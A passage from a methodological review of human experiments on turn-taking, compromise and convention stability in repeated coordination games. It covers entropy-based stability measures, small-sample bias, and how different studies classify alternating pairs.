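A one-step chain can also miss a regular pattern. In AABBAABB, the players take turns winning two rounds in a row. In a long record of this pattern, A and B follow each winner equally often, so the score is 1 bit, as if the winners were random. The eight rounds alone score 0.96. A chain based on the last two winners gives a score of 0, because AA is always followed by B, AB by B, BB by A and BA by A.

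People do take turns in blocks. *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* describes an experiment based on the battle of the sexes, in which each player prefers a different colour. Ten of the 19 human pairs shared the two colours about equally, taking turns either every round or in blocks. One pair began with long blocks and later switched to shorter ones. The experimenters tracked how often each player chose their own colour and how often they chose the left side of the screen, measures that closely resemble Hawkins and Goldstone's two encodings. These shares do not depend on block length, but taking turns in blocks gives the same shares as random choices that come out even.

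Vegetabile and colleagues simulated two-event chains in which each event depended on the previous two. They overestimated the entropy rate when they assumed a one-step chain but estimated it accurately with two or three steps. However, each simulated record had 1,000 events, and laboratory pairs seldom play that long.

### Short records make play look more predictable

The fitted probabilities come from the same rounds that they are then used to score, so they fit the accidents of the record as well as its real regularities. The estimated surprisal is therefore too low on average. De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral (2023), in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences*, note that no estimator of entropy is free of bias for every sequence. The simplest correction they review, the Miller-Madow correction, adds

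(*k* − 1) / 2*N* nats,

where *k* is the number of different events in the record and *N* is the record's length.

We can apply this separately to the events that follow each type of event in a chain. Over 50 rounds there are 49 transitions. With two directions, the shortfall for coin-tossers is 2/98 nats, or 0.03 bits, so they average 0.97 bits instead of 1. With three outcomes it is 6/98 nats, or 0.09 bits, so they average about 1.41 bits instead of 1.5. By chance, about one coin-tossing pair in twenty will score below 0.91 bits on the direction encoding, so a score of 0.95 is not evidence of a convention.

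These errors are small, but they grow quickly as the chain conditions on more past rounds. With three past rounds, there are eight possible histories of directions, and coin-tossers average a little under 0.9 bits. There are 27 possible histories of outcomes for only 47 transitions, so many histories occur just once. Whatever follows such a history gets a fitted probability of 1 and a surprisal of 0, so a chain that conditions on enough rounds will make any record look perfectly predictable. An analyst with 50 rounds therefore has to choose between a short chain, which misses block-wise turns, and a long one, which fits noise.

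Perfectly regular play has no such bias, since a pair that alternates scores 0 however long the record is. The bias therefore pulls the scores of random pairs towards those of regular ones. Vegetabile and colleagues found the same difference in simulated chains with eight possible events. Their estimates for the most predictable chain were close to the true value after about 250 events, while those for a nearly random chain were too low and needed about 1,000 events to get close.

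DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013), in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows*, correct the bias in the entropy estimate by drawing many artificial records from the fitted probabilities. On average, the entropy estimated from these records is lower than the entropy of the fitted probabilities, and adding the difference to the original estimate removes most of the bias. They developed the method for independent events. For a record of play, the artificial records would have to come from the fitted chain to preserve how each round depends on earlier ones.

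Vegetabile and colleagues also tested an estimate based on file compression that needs no assumption about how far back the players look. At each point in a record, it finds the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. Longer stretches mean more predictable behaviour. In short records, the estimate was too high for predictable chains and too low for nearly random ones, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

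A simpler check for a 50-round game is to simulate many coin-tossing pairs over 50 rounds, score them the same way as the real pairs, and compare the two sets of scores. The bias affects both sets, and taking the lower of two scores reduces both.

### Other measures of persistence

Average surprisal combines how long two players took to settle on a pattern with how well they kept to it afterwards. Mohan and Biro (2026), in *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, measured the two separately. In their game, two players see the same two coloured squares and score if they choose the same one. The seven colours form 21 pairs, and the players can succeed every time without communicating if they rank the colours in the same order.

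To decide when a pair had a convention, Mohan and Biro checked whether the players chose the same colour and whether each choice fitted that player's own earlier preferences. Both had to hold in more than 80 per cent of trials in a moving window of 21 trials, and the pair had to stay above that level for 21 windows in a row. The convention began at the first trial of that run. They then measured stability by how often the players' rankings changed over the next 100 trials.

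Among the 19 pairs (of 40) that formed a convention, those who had been told that matching colours would score took 151 trials on average, and those who had not been told took 70. The instructions had no detectable effect on stability. Whether the players could see each other's screens did not significantly affect the time to a convention, but stability was higher for pairs who couldn't see them (0.993 against 0.969, where 1 means that the rankings never changed). A single average over the whole session would have mixed the two effects.

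The drawback of this method is that the analyst has to choose a pattern, a window and a threshold. Two of the pairs settled with fewer than 100 trials left, so they got no stability score. With short windows, chance results can also look like a pattern. If a coin toss decides every round and there are no ties, the winner changes at least eight out of a possible nine times in about 2 per cent of ten-round windows. A 50-round game contains 41 overlapping windows of that length, so some random pairs will appear to have started taking turns. Requiring a long unbroken run of windows, as Mohan and Biro do, makes this much rarer.

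A simpler measure is the share of rounds that fit a pattern, but the result depends on how the pattern is defined. In the sequence of winners ABABAABA, if the pattern is that A wins the odd rounds and B the even ones, only the first five of the eight rounds fit, because A's repeated win shifts the rest of the sequence by one round. If the pattern is that the winner changes each round, six of the seven transitions fit. The second definition describes the play better, because the players broke the alternation once and then resumed it.

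The share also has its own chance level. If both players choose by private coin toss, on average one transition in eight goes from a win by one player to a win by the other, because neither round can be a tie and the winners must differ. If ties never happen, the figure is one in two. The chance level therefore depends on how often the pair ties, so two pairs with the same share may differ in how far they are above it.

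None of these measures shows what would happen if something disturbed the pattern. Hawkins and Goldstone describe stability more formally as convergence to a point attractor, a state that play returns to after a small disturbance, but surprisal measures only how regular the play is. Suppose one pair takes turns by the calendar, with player 1 going to the better shop on odd days. Another pair follows Lau and Mui's strategy, in which any break in the turns sends both players back to choosing at random until they reach different shops. The two records are identical as long as nobody makes a mistake. If an experimenter forces a collision on one day, the first pair returns to its schedule the next day, while the second pair needs about two rounds on average to reach different shops again.

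Mohan and Biro ran a test of this kind by switching the conditions halfway through, so that pairs who had been able to see each other's screens no longer could, and the other pairs now could. Of the 19 pairs with a convention, 16 kept one. The other three had all started with visible screens, and their records had seemed to show that both players ranked the colours the same way. Mohan and Biro concluded that in each of these pairs only one player had a ranking and the other had been copying. No analysis of the order of their choices in the first session could have shown this with certainty, because a player who copies perfectly makes the same choices as a player with that ranking.

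### Regular play and equilibrium

Players can have a low surprisal without being in equilibrium. Two people who both go to the better shop every day have a surprisal of 0, but no threat about later rounds could make this pattern an equilibrium, because it pays each of them less than the 0.8 cents a round that either can secure alone. In a laboratory, 50 rounds of this would suggest that the players are stubborn, or that each expects the other to give in soon.

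Equilibrium play can also have a high surprisal. The 4/5 mixture scores 1 bit, the same as private coin tosses. Even an equilibrium with no randomness can score nearly as high. In the Thue-Morse order, a nearly equal way of taking turns that begins 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, a simple rule fixes every winner in advance. Over a long record, the winner changes in two transitions out of three, so a one-step chain gives the order 0.92 bits. A two-step chain gives it 0.67 bits, because the winner always changes after the same player has won twice in a row and changes half the time otherwise.

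## Experiments with simultaneous choices

In the simplest laboratory version of these games, two people at separate computers choose at the same time, see the result, and choose again. Economists who run these experiments rarely compute efficiency, fairness and stability as Hawkins and Goldstone do. They usually measure efficiency by average earnings or the coordination rate, the share of rounds that end in agreement. To measure stability, they sort pairs by pattern of play and count the rounds each pair took to settle. Few score fairness separately, since a pair that alternates must have roughly equal shares.

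### How often pairs take turns

Kuzmics and colleagues tested their theory, which predicts that patient players alternate, with 62 students at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Each student played ten matches, each with a randomly chosen partner. One player earned 30 points and the other 10 (30 and 1 in one session) if they chose different actions, and both earned nothing if they chose the same one. Some matches lasted 20 rounds. In others, a dice roll after each round ended the match with probability 1/12.

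Kuzmics and colleagues measure efficiency as how often a pair succeeds in the rounds after its first success. Efficiency is 93 per cent by this measure, which leaves out the opening rounds, when players are still colliding. In the sessions with 20-round matches, it is 92 per cent, or about 87 per cent if we count every round.

One of their fairness measures divides the gap between the players' earnings per round by the gap between the two prizes. With two players, this equals the difference in wins divided by the number of rounds, so it doesn't depend on the stakes. It averages 0.05, equivalent to one player winning one more round than the other in every 20. If luck decided 20 rounds, the average would be about 0.18, so these pairs shared far more evenly than they would have by chance.

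In 81 per cent of the matches, the players began alternating immediately after their first success and never deviated. In one session, the screen showed each player how far ahead or behind they were. This was meant to encourage pairs to give the next win to whoever was behind, as in the Thue-Morse order, but 74 per cent of the pairs still alternated perfectly.

The theory predicts the opening rounds less accurately. In the matches that ended by dice roll, players who expect to alternate should go for the 30 points 57 per cent of the time when the other prize is 10, and 63 per cent when it is 1. The students did so 55 and 49 per cent of the time, respectively. They did not go for the 30 points more often when the other prize was almost worthless, perhaps because some expected their partners to be stubborn and gave way.

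Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, found much less alternation among people they recruited through Caltech's laboratory. They looked for people with little experience of turn-taking games, and each pair played a single match of 40 rounds. Each player chose a number from 0 (insist) to 1 (yield). If one player chose 0 and the other 1, they earned 15 and 9 respectively. If both chose 0 or both chose 1, they earned nothing, and numbers in between gave intermediate payoffs.

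Arifovic and Ledyard ran four versions with 20 or 21 pairs each. Players saw only their own payoffs in two versions, and their stakes differed in two. When stakes differed, one agreement paid 20 to the first player and 10 to the second, the other paid 9 to the first and 17 to the second, and a failed round paid each player 3.

| What players saw | Stakes | Same winner throughout | Alternation | Other |
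|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' payoffs | equal | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Both players' payoffs | unequal | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| Own payoffs only | equal | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Own payoffs only | unequal | 65% | 5% | 30% |

Hiding the partner's payoffs reduced alternation, most when the stakes were unequal. Pairs that settled usually did so early. With full information and equal stakes, pairs with a constant winner settled by about round 5 or 6 and alternating pairs by about round 8. Arifovic and Ledyard did not score efficiency or fairness, and they used their classification of pairs as the measure of stability.

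That classification uses only the last four rounds. A pair counts as alternating if the players made opposite choices in all four rounds and both switched between the first and second and again between the third and fourth. Changes between the second and third rounds don't count, so the winners A, B, B, A are classified as alternation and A, A, B, B as a constant winner. Players who take turns winning two rounds in a row could therefore fall into either group, depending on when the game stops.

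Arifovic and Ledyard point out that their rule counts pairs who take longer turns, such as five rounds each, as having a constant winner. Something like this happened in 16 per cent of their pairs. They don't think it affects their conclusions, which concern a model of learning, but it does affect which pattern looks more common. Over all four versions, about 51 per cent of pairs count as having a constant winner and 28 per cent as alternating. If all the pairs with long turns were counted as alternating, the figures would be about 35 and 44 per cent.

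### Turn-taking when players know the last round

In the Battle of the Exes, a player cannot gain by breaking an alternation, even in the last round. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015), in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games*, compared a game of this kind with two in which a player can gain by doing so. In all three, each player chooses to be tough or soft. In the first, a tough player earns 20 against a soft one, who earns 10, and both earn nothing if they make the same choice. The second is the same, except that two tough players earn 11 each. The third is like the second, but a tough player earns 29 against a soft one, who earns 1.

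In the second and third games, being tough pays more whatever the partner does. If both players care only about money and know which round is last, both will be tough in that round. Being soft in the round before then can't make the partner softer in the last one, so both will be tough there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the theory predicts that both will be tough in every round.

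Sibly and colleagues had 16 pairs play each game for 30 rounds without communication, and another 16 pairs play it with a chat window. They counted a pair as taking turns if the players switched roles four times in a row at any point.

| Game | Chat | Pairs taking turns, of 16 | Still taking turns in the last round | Broke off in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10, nothing otherwise | no | 10 | 9 | |
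| 20 and 10, nothing otherwise | yes | 15 | 14 | |
| 20 and 10, or 11 each | no | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 and 10, or 11 each | yes | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| 29 and 1, or 11 each | no | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| 29 and 1, or 11 each | yes | 16 | 10 | 6 |

Turn-taking was about as common in the two games where theory rules it out as in the one where it is an equilibrium. Chat made it nearly universal. Breaking off in the last round gains a player only 1 point in the second game and 10 in the third, yet without chat a larger share of turn-taking pairs broke off in the second game. The numbers are too small to conclude that the temptation doesn't matter, but they are no evidence that more money at stake leads to more breaking off.

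Sibly and colleagues explain the results by dividing people into three kinds. Cooperative people enjoy taking turns and do so to the end. Self-seeking people take turns until the last round and then stop. Competitive people refuse to earn less than their partner and never take turns. This explanation fits the data, but the kinds are inferred from behaviour. Someone who is tough throughout might be competitive, or might expect the partner to be competitive.

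Sibly and colleagues measured stability by counting interruptions to turn-taking. Without chat, 7 of the 10 turn-taking pairs in the first game had none. Breaking the pattern in that game costs both players money, and none of the six interruptions benefited the player who caused it, so they were probably mistakes. In the second game, all six interruptions favoured one player, which suggests that some people were trying to steal a turn.

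End-of-game effects are hard to see in totals. A pair in the second game that alternates for 29 rounds and is tough in the thirtieth loses 8 points out of 900, which hardly affects its efficiency score, but the pair would fail a test based on the last four rounds. A pair that is tough in every round collects 22 points out of 30 a round, an efficiency of 0.73, with equal earnings.

### The compromise option

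Some experimenters add an equal but inefficient agreement to the game. *Compromise and Coordination* (He and Wu, 2018) starts from a game in which the players earn 250 and 50 if they both choose X, 50 and 250 if they both choose Y, and nothing if their choices differ. It then adds an option Z that pays each player 100 if both choose it.

A pair that always compromises collects 200 of a possible 300 in each round, so its efficiency is 0.67. Its payoff fairness is 1, and its play is completely predictable. Win-count fairness is undefined because neither player gets the higher payoff in any round. Alternation also gives equal earnings, but each player averages 150 a round instead of 100.

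He and Wu recruited 208 people in Shanghai and had them play 30 rounds, either with the same partner throughout or with someone drawn each round from a group of six. They report the coordination rate and measure efficiency by average earnings. The last column here divides those earnings by 150.

| Partners | Compromise available | Coordination rate | Average earnings per round | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
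| Changing | no | 0.53 | 79.3 | 0.53 |
| Changing | yes | 0.75 | 76.0 | 0.51 |
| Fixed | no | 0.80 | 120.7 | 0.80 |
| Fixed | yes | 0.80 | 101.4 | 0.68 |

With changing partners, the compromise greatly increased the coordination rate but did not raise earnings. Nine of the 11 groups settled on it, but each agreement was worth less, and the two groups that failed to settle did very badly. Measuring only the coordination rate would therefore make the compromise look helpful.

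When partners were fixed, adding a compromise option left the coordination rate unchanged but lowered earnings by 16 per cent. Without the option, 16 of 21 pairs alternated, two settled on one player's favourite, and three never coordinated. With the option, 9 of 20 pairs alternated and 7 compromised. In the second half of the game, players who alternated earned 147 a round, while those who compromised earned 99.

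Some pairs compromised and earned 100 each per round, although alternating would have earned them 150 each on average. He and Wu found no significant difference in willingness to take risks between compromisers and alternators, and they favour the explanation that alternation is more complicated. Compromising pairs settled after 3.9 rounds on average and alternating pairs after 6.4, although this difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.08). Even if players earned nothing while they searched, each player would lose only about 260 over the extra 2.6 rounds, and alternation recovers that in a little over five rounds.

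The case for complexity relies mostly on ruling out other explanations. Another possible explanation is that players doubt their partner will reciprocate. A player who accepts 50 now depends on the partner to accept 50 next time, whereas with the compromise neither player ever owes the other anything.

### Varying how unequal the other agreements are

Researchers at Shandong University extended this experiment in *Compromise or Alternation?* (2026). They kept the compromise at 100 each and varied how the unequal agreements split a total of 300, using 250 and 50, 220 and 80, or 180 and 120. In April 2020, 96 students from Tsinghua University played online. After 20 practice rounds, they played three phases of 20 rounds, with a new partner for each phase. The published rates are consistent with 18 pairs per phase in the most unequal game and 15 in each of the others.

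| Unequal payoffs | Coordination rate | Rounds ending in the compromise | Rounds ending in an unequal agreement | Earnings per player per round | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 and 50 | 87.4% | 11.6% | 75.8% | about 125 | 0.84 |
| 220 and 80 | 90.9% | 9.6% | 81.3% | about 132 | 0.88 |
| 180 and 120 | 89.4% | 1.9% | 87.6% | about 133 | 0.89 |

(The earnings and efficiency here follow from the rates.)

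People compromised more when the alternatives were more unequal. With payoffs of 180 and 120, the compromise is worse for both players than either unequal agreement, so there is little reason to choose it. With 250 and 50, the player who gives way gets 50 less than under the compromise. Alternating between the unequal agreements gives each player an average of 150 a round in all three games, so players who thought only of long-run averages would have compromised equally often in each. They seem to have cared about how little they would get in a bad round, or about the risk that the partner would not give way in turn.

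Alternation was the most common pattern in all three games. Fewer pairs alternated at 250 and 50 than at 220 and 80 (p = 0.04). The researchers state the opposite in their numbered summary of this result, but the rates in the table agree with the test.

The evidence for a difference in coordination rates is weaker than reported. The researchers report that coordination was significantly less common at 250 and 50 than at 180 and 120 (p = 0.047). We get exactly this p-value if we treat every player's result in every round as a separate observation. But the two partners always succeed or fail together, and a pair's rounds are not independent. Counting each round once per pair raises p to about 0.16, even before correcting for the dependence between rounds. The difference in compromise rates is much larger, but it may depend on a few pairs, since the 125 compromise rounds in the most unequal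 game could come from six or seven pairs that compromised for a whole phase.

The researchers describe a "fairness trap", in which high inequality pushes people towards a fair but wasteful compromise. In the most unequal game, each player lost about 25 tokens a round compared with perfect alternation. Failed rounds account for 19 of these and the compromise for only 6. Players in the least unequal game earned 8 tokens more than those in the most unequal game, and the compromise explains about 5 of those 8. But this experiment had no version without the compromise, so it can't show whether those who compromised would otherwise have alternated or failed.

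The students in Shanghai compromised much more often than the Tsinghua students in the same game with 250 and 50, and earned only 101 a round. The Tsinghua students had a practice phase and several partners, so experience may make players less likely to compromise, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

*Compromise or Alternation?* also measures fairness, as the difference between the two partners' average payoffs in a phase. At 250 and 50, this difference fell from 12.8 tokens in the first phase to 0.6 in the third. The measure depends on the stakes, since one extra win in 20 rounds makes a difference of 10 tokens at 250 and 50, 7 at 220 and 80, and 3 at 180 and 120. The payoff differences were still larger at 180 and 120 than at 220 and 80, so the partners' difference in wins was more than twice as large at 180 and 120.

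This is because some pairs in the least unequal game let the same player win nearly every round. The loser still got 120 and apparently found that acceptable. In other pairs, one player won until around round 11 to 13, when the loser stopped giving way. After one or two failed rounds, the other player gave way for the rest of the phase. Such pairs may finish with nearly equal totals without taking turns in the usual sense.

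### When equal turns bring unequal pay

In all the games with a compromise, equal turns give equal earnings. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, studied games where equal turns give unequal earnings. One player's favourite agreement pays that player 10θ and the partner nothing, where θ is a whole number from 1 to 5. The partner's favourite pays the partner 10 and the first player nothing. If they fail to agree, both lose 1. When θ is 2, the three obvious ways to play score as follows.

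| Pattern when θ is 2 | Average payoffs | Efficiency | Win-count fairness | Payoff fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the agreement worth 20 | 20 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal turns | 10 and 5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One turn for the first player, then two for the partner | 6.7 and 6.7 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two fairness measures each give full marks to a different pattern, and neither of those patterns is the most efficient one. (A win here is a round that ends in a player's own favourite agreement.)

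Romero and Zhang had 144 students at the University of Arizona play five matches each, always with a new partner. After each round, the match continued with probability 0.99, and matches lasted between 67 and 142 rounds. In matches with unequal stakes, 23 per cent of pairs settled on equal turns, 18 per cent on equal pay, only 5 per cent on always choosing the more valuable agreement, and another 5 per cent on always choosing the less valuable one. About half settled on none of these.

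In the first match, 58 per cent of the pairs with equal stakes settled on one of the three patterns, compared with 25 per cent of the pairs with θ = 5. Their coordination rates were much closer, at 0.64 and 0.57. Unequal stakes therefore had a bigger effect on whether pairs settled on a pattern than on how often they coordinated.

Some pairs disagreed about what was fair. In one match with θ = 2, the player with the higher stakes kept offering equal turns while the partner held out for equal pay. Both earned 4.5 a round, so their payoff fairness was perfect, but they would have earned 6.7 each if they had agreed on equal pay from the start. Afterwards, one wrote about trying to make everyone earn equal money, and the other about taking turns regardless of the payouts. Romero and Zhang note that players tended to prefer the rule that favoured them.

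### Deciding which pairs alternate

Researchers use different rules to decide whether a pair alternates, so the shares of alternating pairs in different studies are hard to compare.

| Study | Rounds examined | What counts as taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Kuzmics and colleagues | from the first success to the end | no slip at all, or, in a looser version, turn-taking in the last two rounds |
| Arifovic and Ledyard | last 4 of 40 | opposite choices in every round, with a switch within each half |
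| Sibly and colleagues | any of 30 | four switches in a row |
| He and Wu | mainly the settled part of 30 | turns of one or several rounds, with few failures in the last ten |
| *Compromise or Alternation?* | rounds 11 to 20 of 20 | alternation for more than four rounds |
| Romero and Zhang | backwards from the last round | a fit of more than 20 rounds, allowing three exceptions |

A pair that alternates for 19 rounds and then collides in the twentieth fails both versions of Kuzmics and colleagues' rule, and Arifovic and Ledyard's rule classes it as "other". The same pair passes the rules in Sibly and colleagues and in *Compromise or Alternation?*. He and Wu would count a pair that takes turns in blocks as alternating, but Arifovic and Ledyard might count it as having a constant winner. This probably explains part of the difference between He and Wu's 16 alternating pairs out of 21 and Arifovic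 and Ledyard's 40 per cent, since the people in both studies played only one match.

Random play is unlikely to count as turn-taking under any of these rules, because random players tie too often. Two people who toss private coins would pass Arifovic and Ledyard's test for alternation in one of every 64 matches on average. Pairs with a real but unusual pattern are a larger problem. The looser rules are better at showing whether a pair ever learned to take turns, while the rules based on the end of play show whether it was still doing so. Reporting both, as Kuzmics and colleagues do, shows how much the results depend on the rule.

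### Learning from earlier partners

People who have taken turns with one partner may do so sooner with the next. Timothy Cason, Sau-Him Lau and Vai-Lam Mui studied this in 2013 with a game about sharing a common resource, in which the players did not know when the game would end. According to Sibly and colleagues' summary, people with experience of turn-taking were more likely to take turns again and to teach an inexperienced partner.

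A player can silently teach a partner to alternate by alternating regardless of what the partner does. Arifovic and Ledyard describe a typical match in which one player alternates from the first round and the other soon joins in. Each collision before then lowers the teacher's earnings, so teaching is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain.

*Compromise or Alternation?* compares pairs by whether their players had alternated with an earlier partner. Pairs in which both players had done so were the most likely to alternate, followed by pairs in which one had, and then by pairs in which neither had. In the second phase, the difference between the first and last groups was significant (p = 0.01). This doesn't prove that experience was the cause, because players who alternated early may have been more inclined to alternate from the start. In the two more unequal games, pairs that alternated began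 sooner in the last phase than in the first, which is better evidence of learning.

Romero and Zhang avoid self-selection by varying the order of the games. Half of the groups started with equal stakes, which then became more unequal from match to match. The other half played the same games in reverse order. Among matches with unequal stakes, 34 per cent settled on equal turns in the groups that started with equal stakes, and 12 per cent did in the other groups. For equal pay, the figures were 14 and 22 per cent. Both halves played the same games, so what players had done before affected which kind of fairness they chose.

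Experience can also teach people to break off turn-taking. In another experiment by Sibly and colleagues, 32 students played the game with payoffs of 29 and 1 for 14 rounds with each of five partners, without chat. Nine of the 16 pairs took turns in the first match and ten in the fifth, while the number of pairs in which someone broke off in the final round rose from two to six. Neither change was statistically significant, but the results give no sign that practice makes people more cooperative in the final round.

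Mohan and Biro studied interaction between partners whose interests do not conflict, since both players in their colour-matching game score the same whichever colour they agree on. Their study therefore cannot measure fairness, but it tracks persistence more closely than the studies of conflict do, because they recorded when each convention began and counted later changes. Among the studies of conflict, the closest is by Sibly and colleagues, who counted interruptions, but in two of their games a player could gain by causing one. No player could gain this way in the colour game, so it was easier for a convention to last.

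In the second part of Mohan and Biro's study, 21 people who had already formed a convention each played with a newcomer for 588 trials, and neither player could see the other's screen. The experienced players passed on the knowledge that a shared ranking works, and these pairs formed conventions faster than the earlier pairs had. Each pair arrived at its own ranking of the colours rather than adopting the experienced player's.

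## Experiments in which players move in real time

Hawkins and Goldstone had people play the Battle of the Exes both with simultaneous choices and with movement in real time, and computed efficiency, fairness and stability for each version. Players who choose simultaneously learn of a collision only after they have lost the round, while players who move in real time can often see each other coming and turn back.

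### The game with moving avatars

In one experiment, 568 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played in 284 pairs. Each player controlled an avatar on a screen with one target at the top and one at the bottom. The avatars started at opposite ends, about equally far from both targets. One target paid 1 cent, and the other paid 2 cents in the low-stakes games and 4 cents in the high-stakes games. The position of the higher-paying target changed at random from round to round.

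In the simultaneous version, each player clicked on a target without seeing the other's choice and could not change course once the avatars started moving. In the real-time version, players could secretly pick a first destination during a three-second countdown, then change course at any time, and each saw the other's changes immediately. The avatars took about eight seconds to reach a target, slow enough that a fast internet connection or quick hand movements gave little advantage.

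A round ended when an avatar reached a target. If the other avatar was touching a ring around the same target, the round was a tie and paid nothing. Otherwise the player who reached the target got its value, and the other player got the value of the other target, wherever their avatar was. A player could therefore race for the better target, swerve away at the last moment and still collect the cent for the other one.

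Each pair played only one of the four versions, for 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes. The analysis covers 223 pairs, after Hawkins and Goldstone excluded those in which a player quit or was inactive for at least five rounds. They recruited players for the four versions in separate batches, so the groups may also differ in who happened to be online.

| Version | Pairs | Efficiency | Win-count fairness | Fairness if luck decided each win | Surprisal |
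|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, 2 and 1 cents | 52 | 0.70 | 0.62 | about 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Simultaneous, 4 and 1 cents | 56 | 0.69 | 0.51 | about 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Real time, 2 and 1 cents | 46 | 0.84 | 0.69 | about 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Real time, 4 and 1 cents | 69 | 0.84 | 0.69 | about 0.79 | 0.56 |

(The figures are means over pairs. The column on luck is not from the experiment. It applies the binomial calculation to the average number of rounds without a tie.)

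### Fewer ties, and fairer shares at high stakes

In a 50-round game, the average pair tied 8 times when players could see each other moving in real time and 15 or 16 times when they chose simultaneously. At high stakes, the real-time pairs earned an average of 210 of the possible 250 cents, compared with about 172 cents for pairs choosing simultaneously. The size of the stakes had no detectable effect on efficiency in either version.

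The evidence that real-time play is fairer is weaker. At high stakes, mean fairness was 0.69 in real time and 0.51 with simultaneous choices, a significant difference (p = 0.003). At low stakes, the means were 0.69 and 0.62, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.198). Indiana University's account for general readers presents real-time play as fairer without this qualification.

The scores tended to cluster at two levels, probably 0 (dominance) and 1 (alternation). All four means are below the level expected by chance, but because of this clustering they don't necessarily show that players generally shared less evenly than people tossing coins.

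Suppose that in some pairs the same player wins every round, and that the other pairs share about as evenly as they would by chance. The simultaneous high-stakes group would then reach its mean of 0.51 if a third of its pairs had a constant winner. If the other pairs alternated perfectly instead, half of all pairs would need to have a constant winner. The same calculation gives between about 13 and 31 per cent for the real-time groups. Real pairs don't divide this neatly, but a minority of very one-sided pairs can pull the mean below chance even when most pairs share well.

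### Stability depends on the stakes

When players moved in real time, the low-stakes and high-stakes groups had the same mean efficiency and fairness and differed only in stability. Average surprisal, which is low when play is predictable, was 0.71 at low stakes and 0.56 at high stakes. With simultaneous choices, surprisal was nearly the same at both levels. Compared with simultaneous choices, seeing the other player move made play less predictable at low stakes and more predictable at high stakes, and both differences were significant (p < 0.0001).

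Hawkins and Goldstone reverse this result in one sentence of the article, where they write that high-stakes real-time pairs had higher surprisal than the simultaneous pairs and that low-stakes real-time pairs had lower surprisal. The caption of a supplementary plot is also confusing, because it places the low-stakes real-time curve above the others in a plot of cumulative distributions, where a higher curve normally means lower values. But the means, the tests, the abstract and Indiana University's account all indicate that the high-stakes pairs were more stable, so the sentence is almost certainly a mistake.

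The pairs also settled on different kinds of convention. Signal-following was more common with simultaneous choices than in real time (p = 0.002).

### The conflict within a round

To find out why stakes mattered, Hawkins and Goldstone examined how players moved during each real-time round. When both players head for the better target, one usually gives way. The peel-off time is the share of the round that passes before this happens. It is 0 if the players head for different targets from the start and 1 if neither gives way.

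A pair with any settled convention, whether alternation, signal-following or dominance, should have peel-off times near 0, because both players know in advance who goes where. Unlike surprisal, peel-off time doesn't require the analyst to choose which feature of play to encode. But it needs a record of movements, so it can't be computed for simultaneous choices.

High-stakes pairs fought harder at first, with longer peel-off times than low-stakes pairs in roughly the first seventh of the game (p = 0.0062). The two groups' times crossed about a fifth of the way through, at round 10 of 50 or round 12 of 60. From about a quarter of the way through, the high-stakes pairs had the shorter times (p < 0.0001). Conflict rose again in the last several rounds at low stakes but not at high stakes. We would expect this if fewer low-stakes pairs had a convention, since a player without one has no future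 turns to protect in the final rounds.

These p-values are too small because the tests treated rounds played by the same pair as independent. The tests used several hundred early observations and more than four thousand late ones, but there were only 115 real-time pairs, so the observations must be single rounds. The crossover remains when the early and late periods begin and end at different points, but that doesn't solve this problem.

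Efficiency captures almost none of this conflict. If both players in a pair race for the better target in every round, and one of them always swerves when 90 per cent of the round has passed, their efficiency is 1, the same as for a pair that alternates without ever crossing paths. Only disputes in which neither player gives way lower the score. In the real-time groups, these were the 16 per cent of rounds that ended in ties, and the score doesn't depend on how much conflict there was in the other 84 per cent.

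This is because the reward arrives at the end of the round and doesn't shrink with delay. If the players earned money only for the time after one of them gave way, the pair that always swerves at 90 per cent would have an efficiency of 0.1.

### Social canalization

Hawkins and Goldstone explain the effect of stakes partly by analogy with genetic assimilation, in which a trait that first appears as a response to the environment becomes inherited. Biologists exposed fruit fly embryos to ether, which caused some of them to grow a second thorax. After 20 generations of breeding from the affected flies, some descendants grew a second thorax without any ether. By this analogy, high-stakes pairs began by fighting over the better target within each round, and the fights led them to a convention that lasted across rounds and made fighting unnecessary.

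The other process is canalization, the robustness of a trait to changes in genes or environment. If an animal reliably acquires a trait as it develops, there is weaker selection for genes that build it in. Similarly, low-stakes pairs could dodge each other at the last moment, so they had less reason to form a convention. Hawkins and Goldstone call their whole account "social canalization". Real-time play can replace a convention when little is at stake, but it helps to create one when more is at stake.

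When players chose simultaneously, stakes made no significant difference to stability, which supports part of this account. A bigger prize doesn't produce conventions by itself. But players who can watch their partner don't always give up a convention they already have. Mohan and Biro's pairs, who had no conflict of interest, kept theirs even once they could see their partner's screen.

The account's weakness is that its two processes work in opposite directions, so it could have explained the reverse result just as easily. An experiment with only two levels of stakes also can't show where one process takes over from the other. Indiana University goes further in its account, advising groups to work through early contention and saying it leads to good conventions later. But the published comparison is between high-stakes and low-stakes pairs, and higher stakes might cause both the early fights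 and the later conventions. A better test would be whether, among pairs with the same stakes, those that fought most at the start became the most stable.

### When payoffs flow continuously

Hawkins and Goldstone kept the division into rounds and allowed free movement only within them. Other experimenters have removed the rounds. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students play the prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time with a new partner each time. The players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and points accumulated at a rate that depended on their current choices. Typical pairs spent 89 per cent of the time in mutual cooperation. When Friedman and Oprea divided the 60 seconds into eight stages, the figure fell to 25 per cent, and when each player's final choice decided everything, it was zero. (These are medians. Hawkins and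 Goldstone give the middle figure as 50 per cent, which is right for only one of the four sets of payoffs.)

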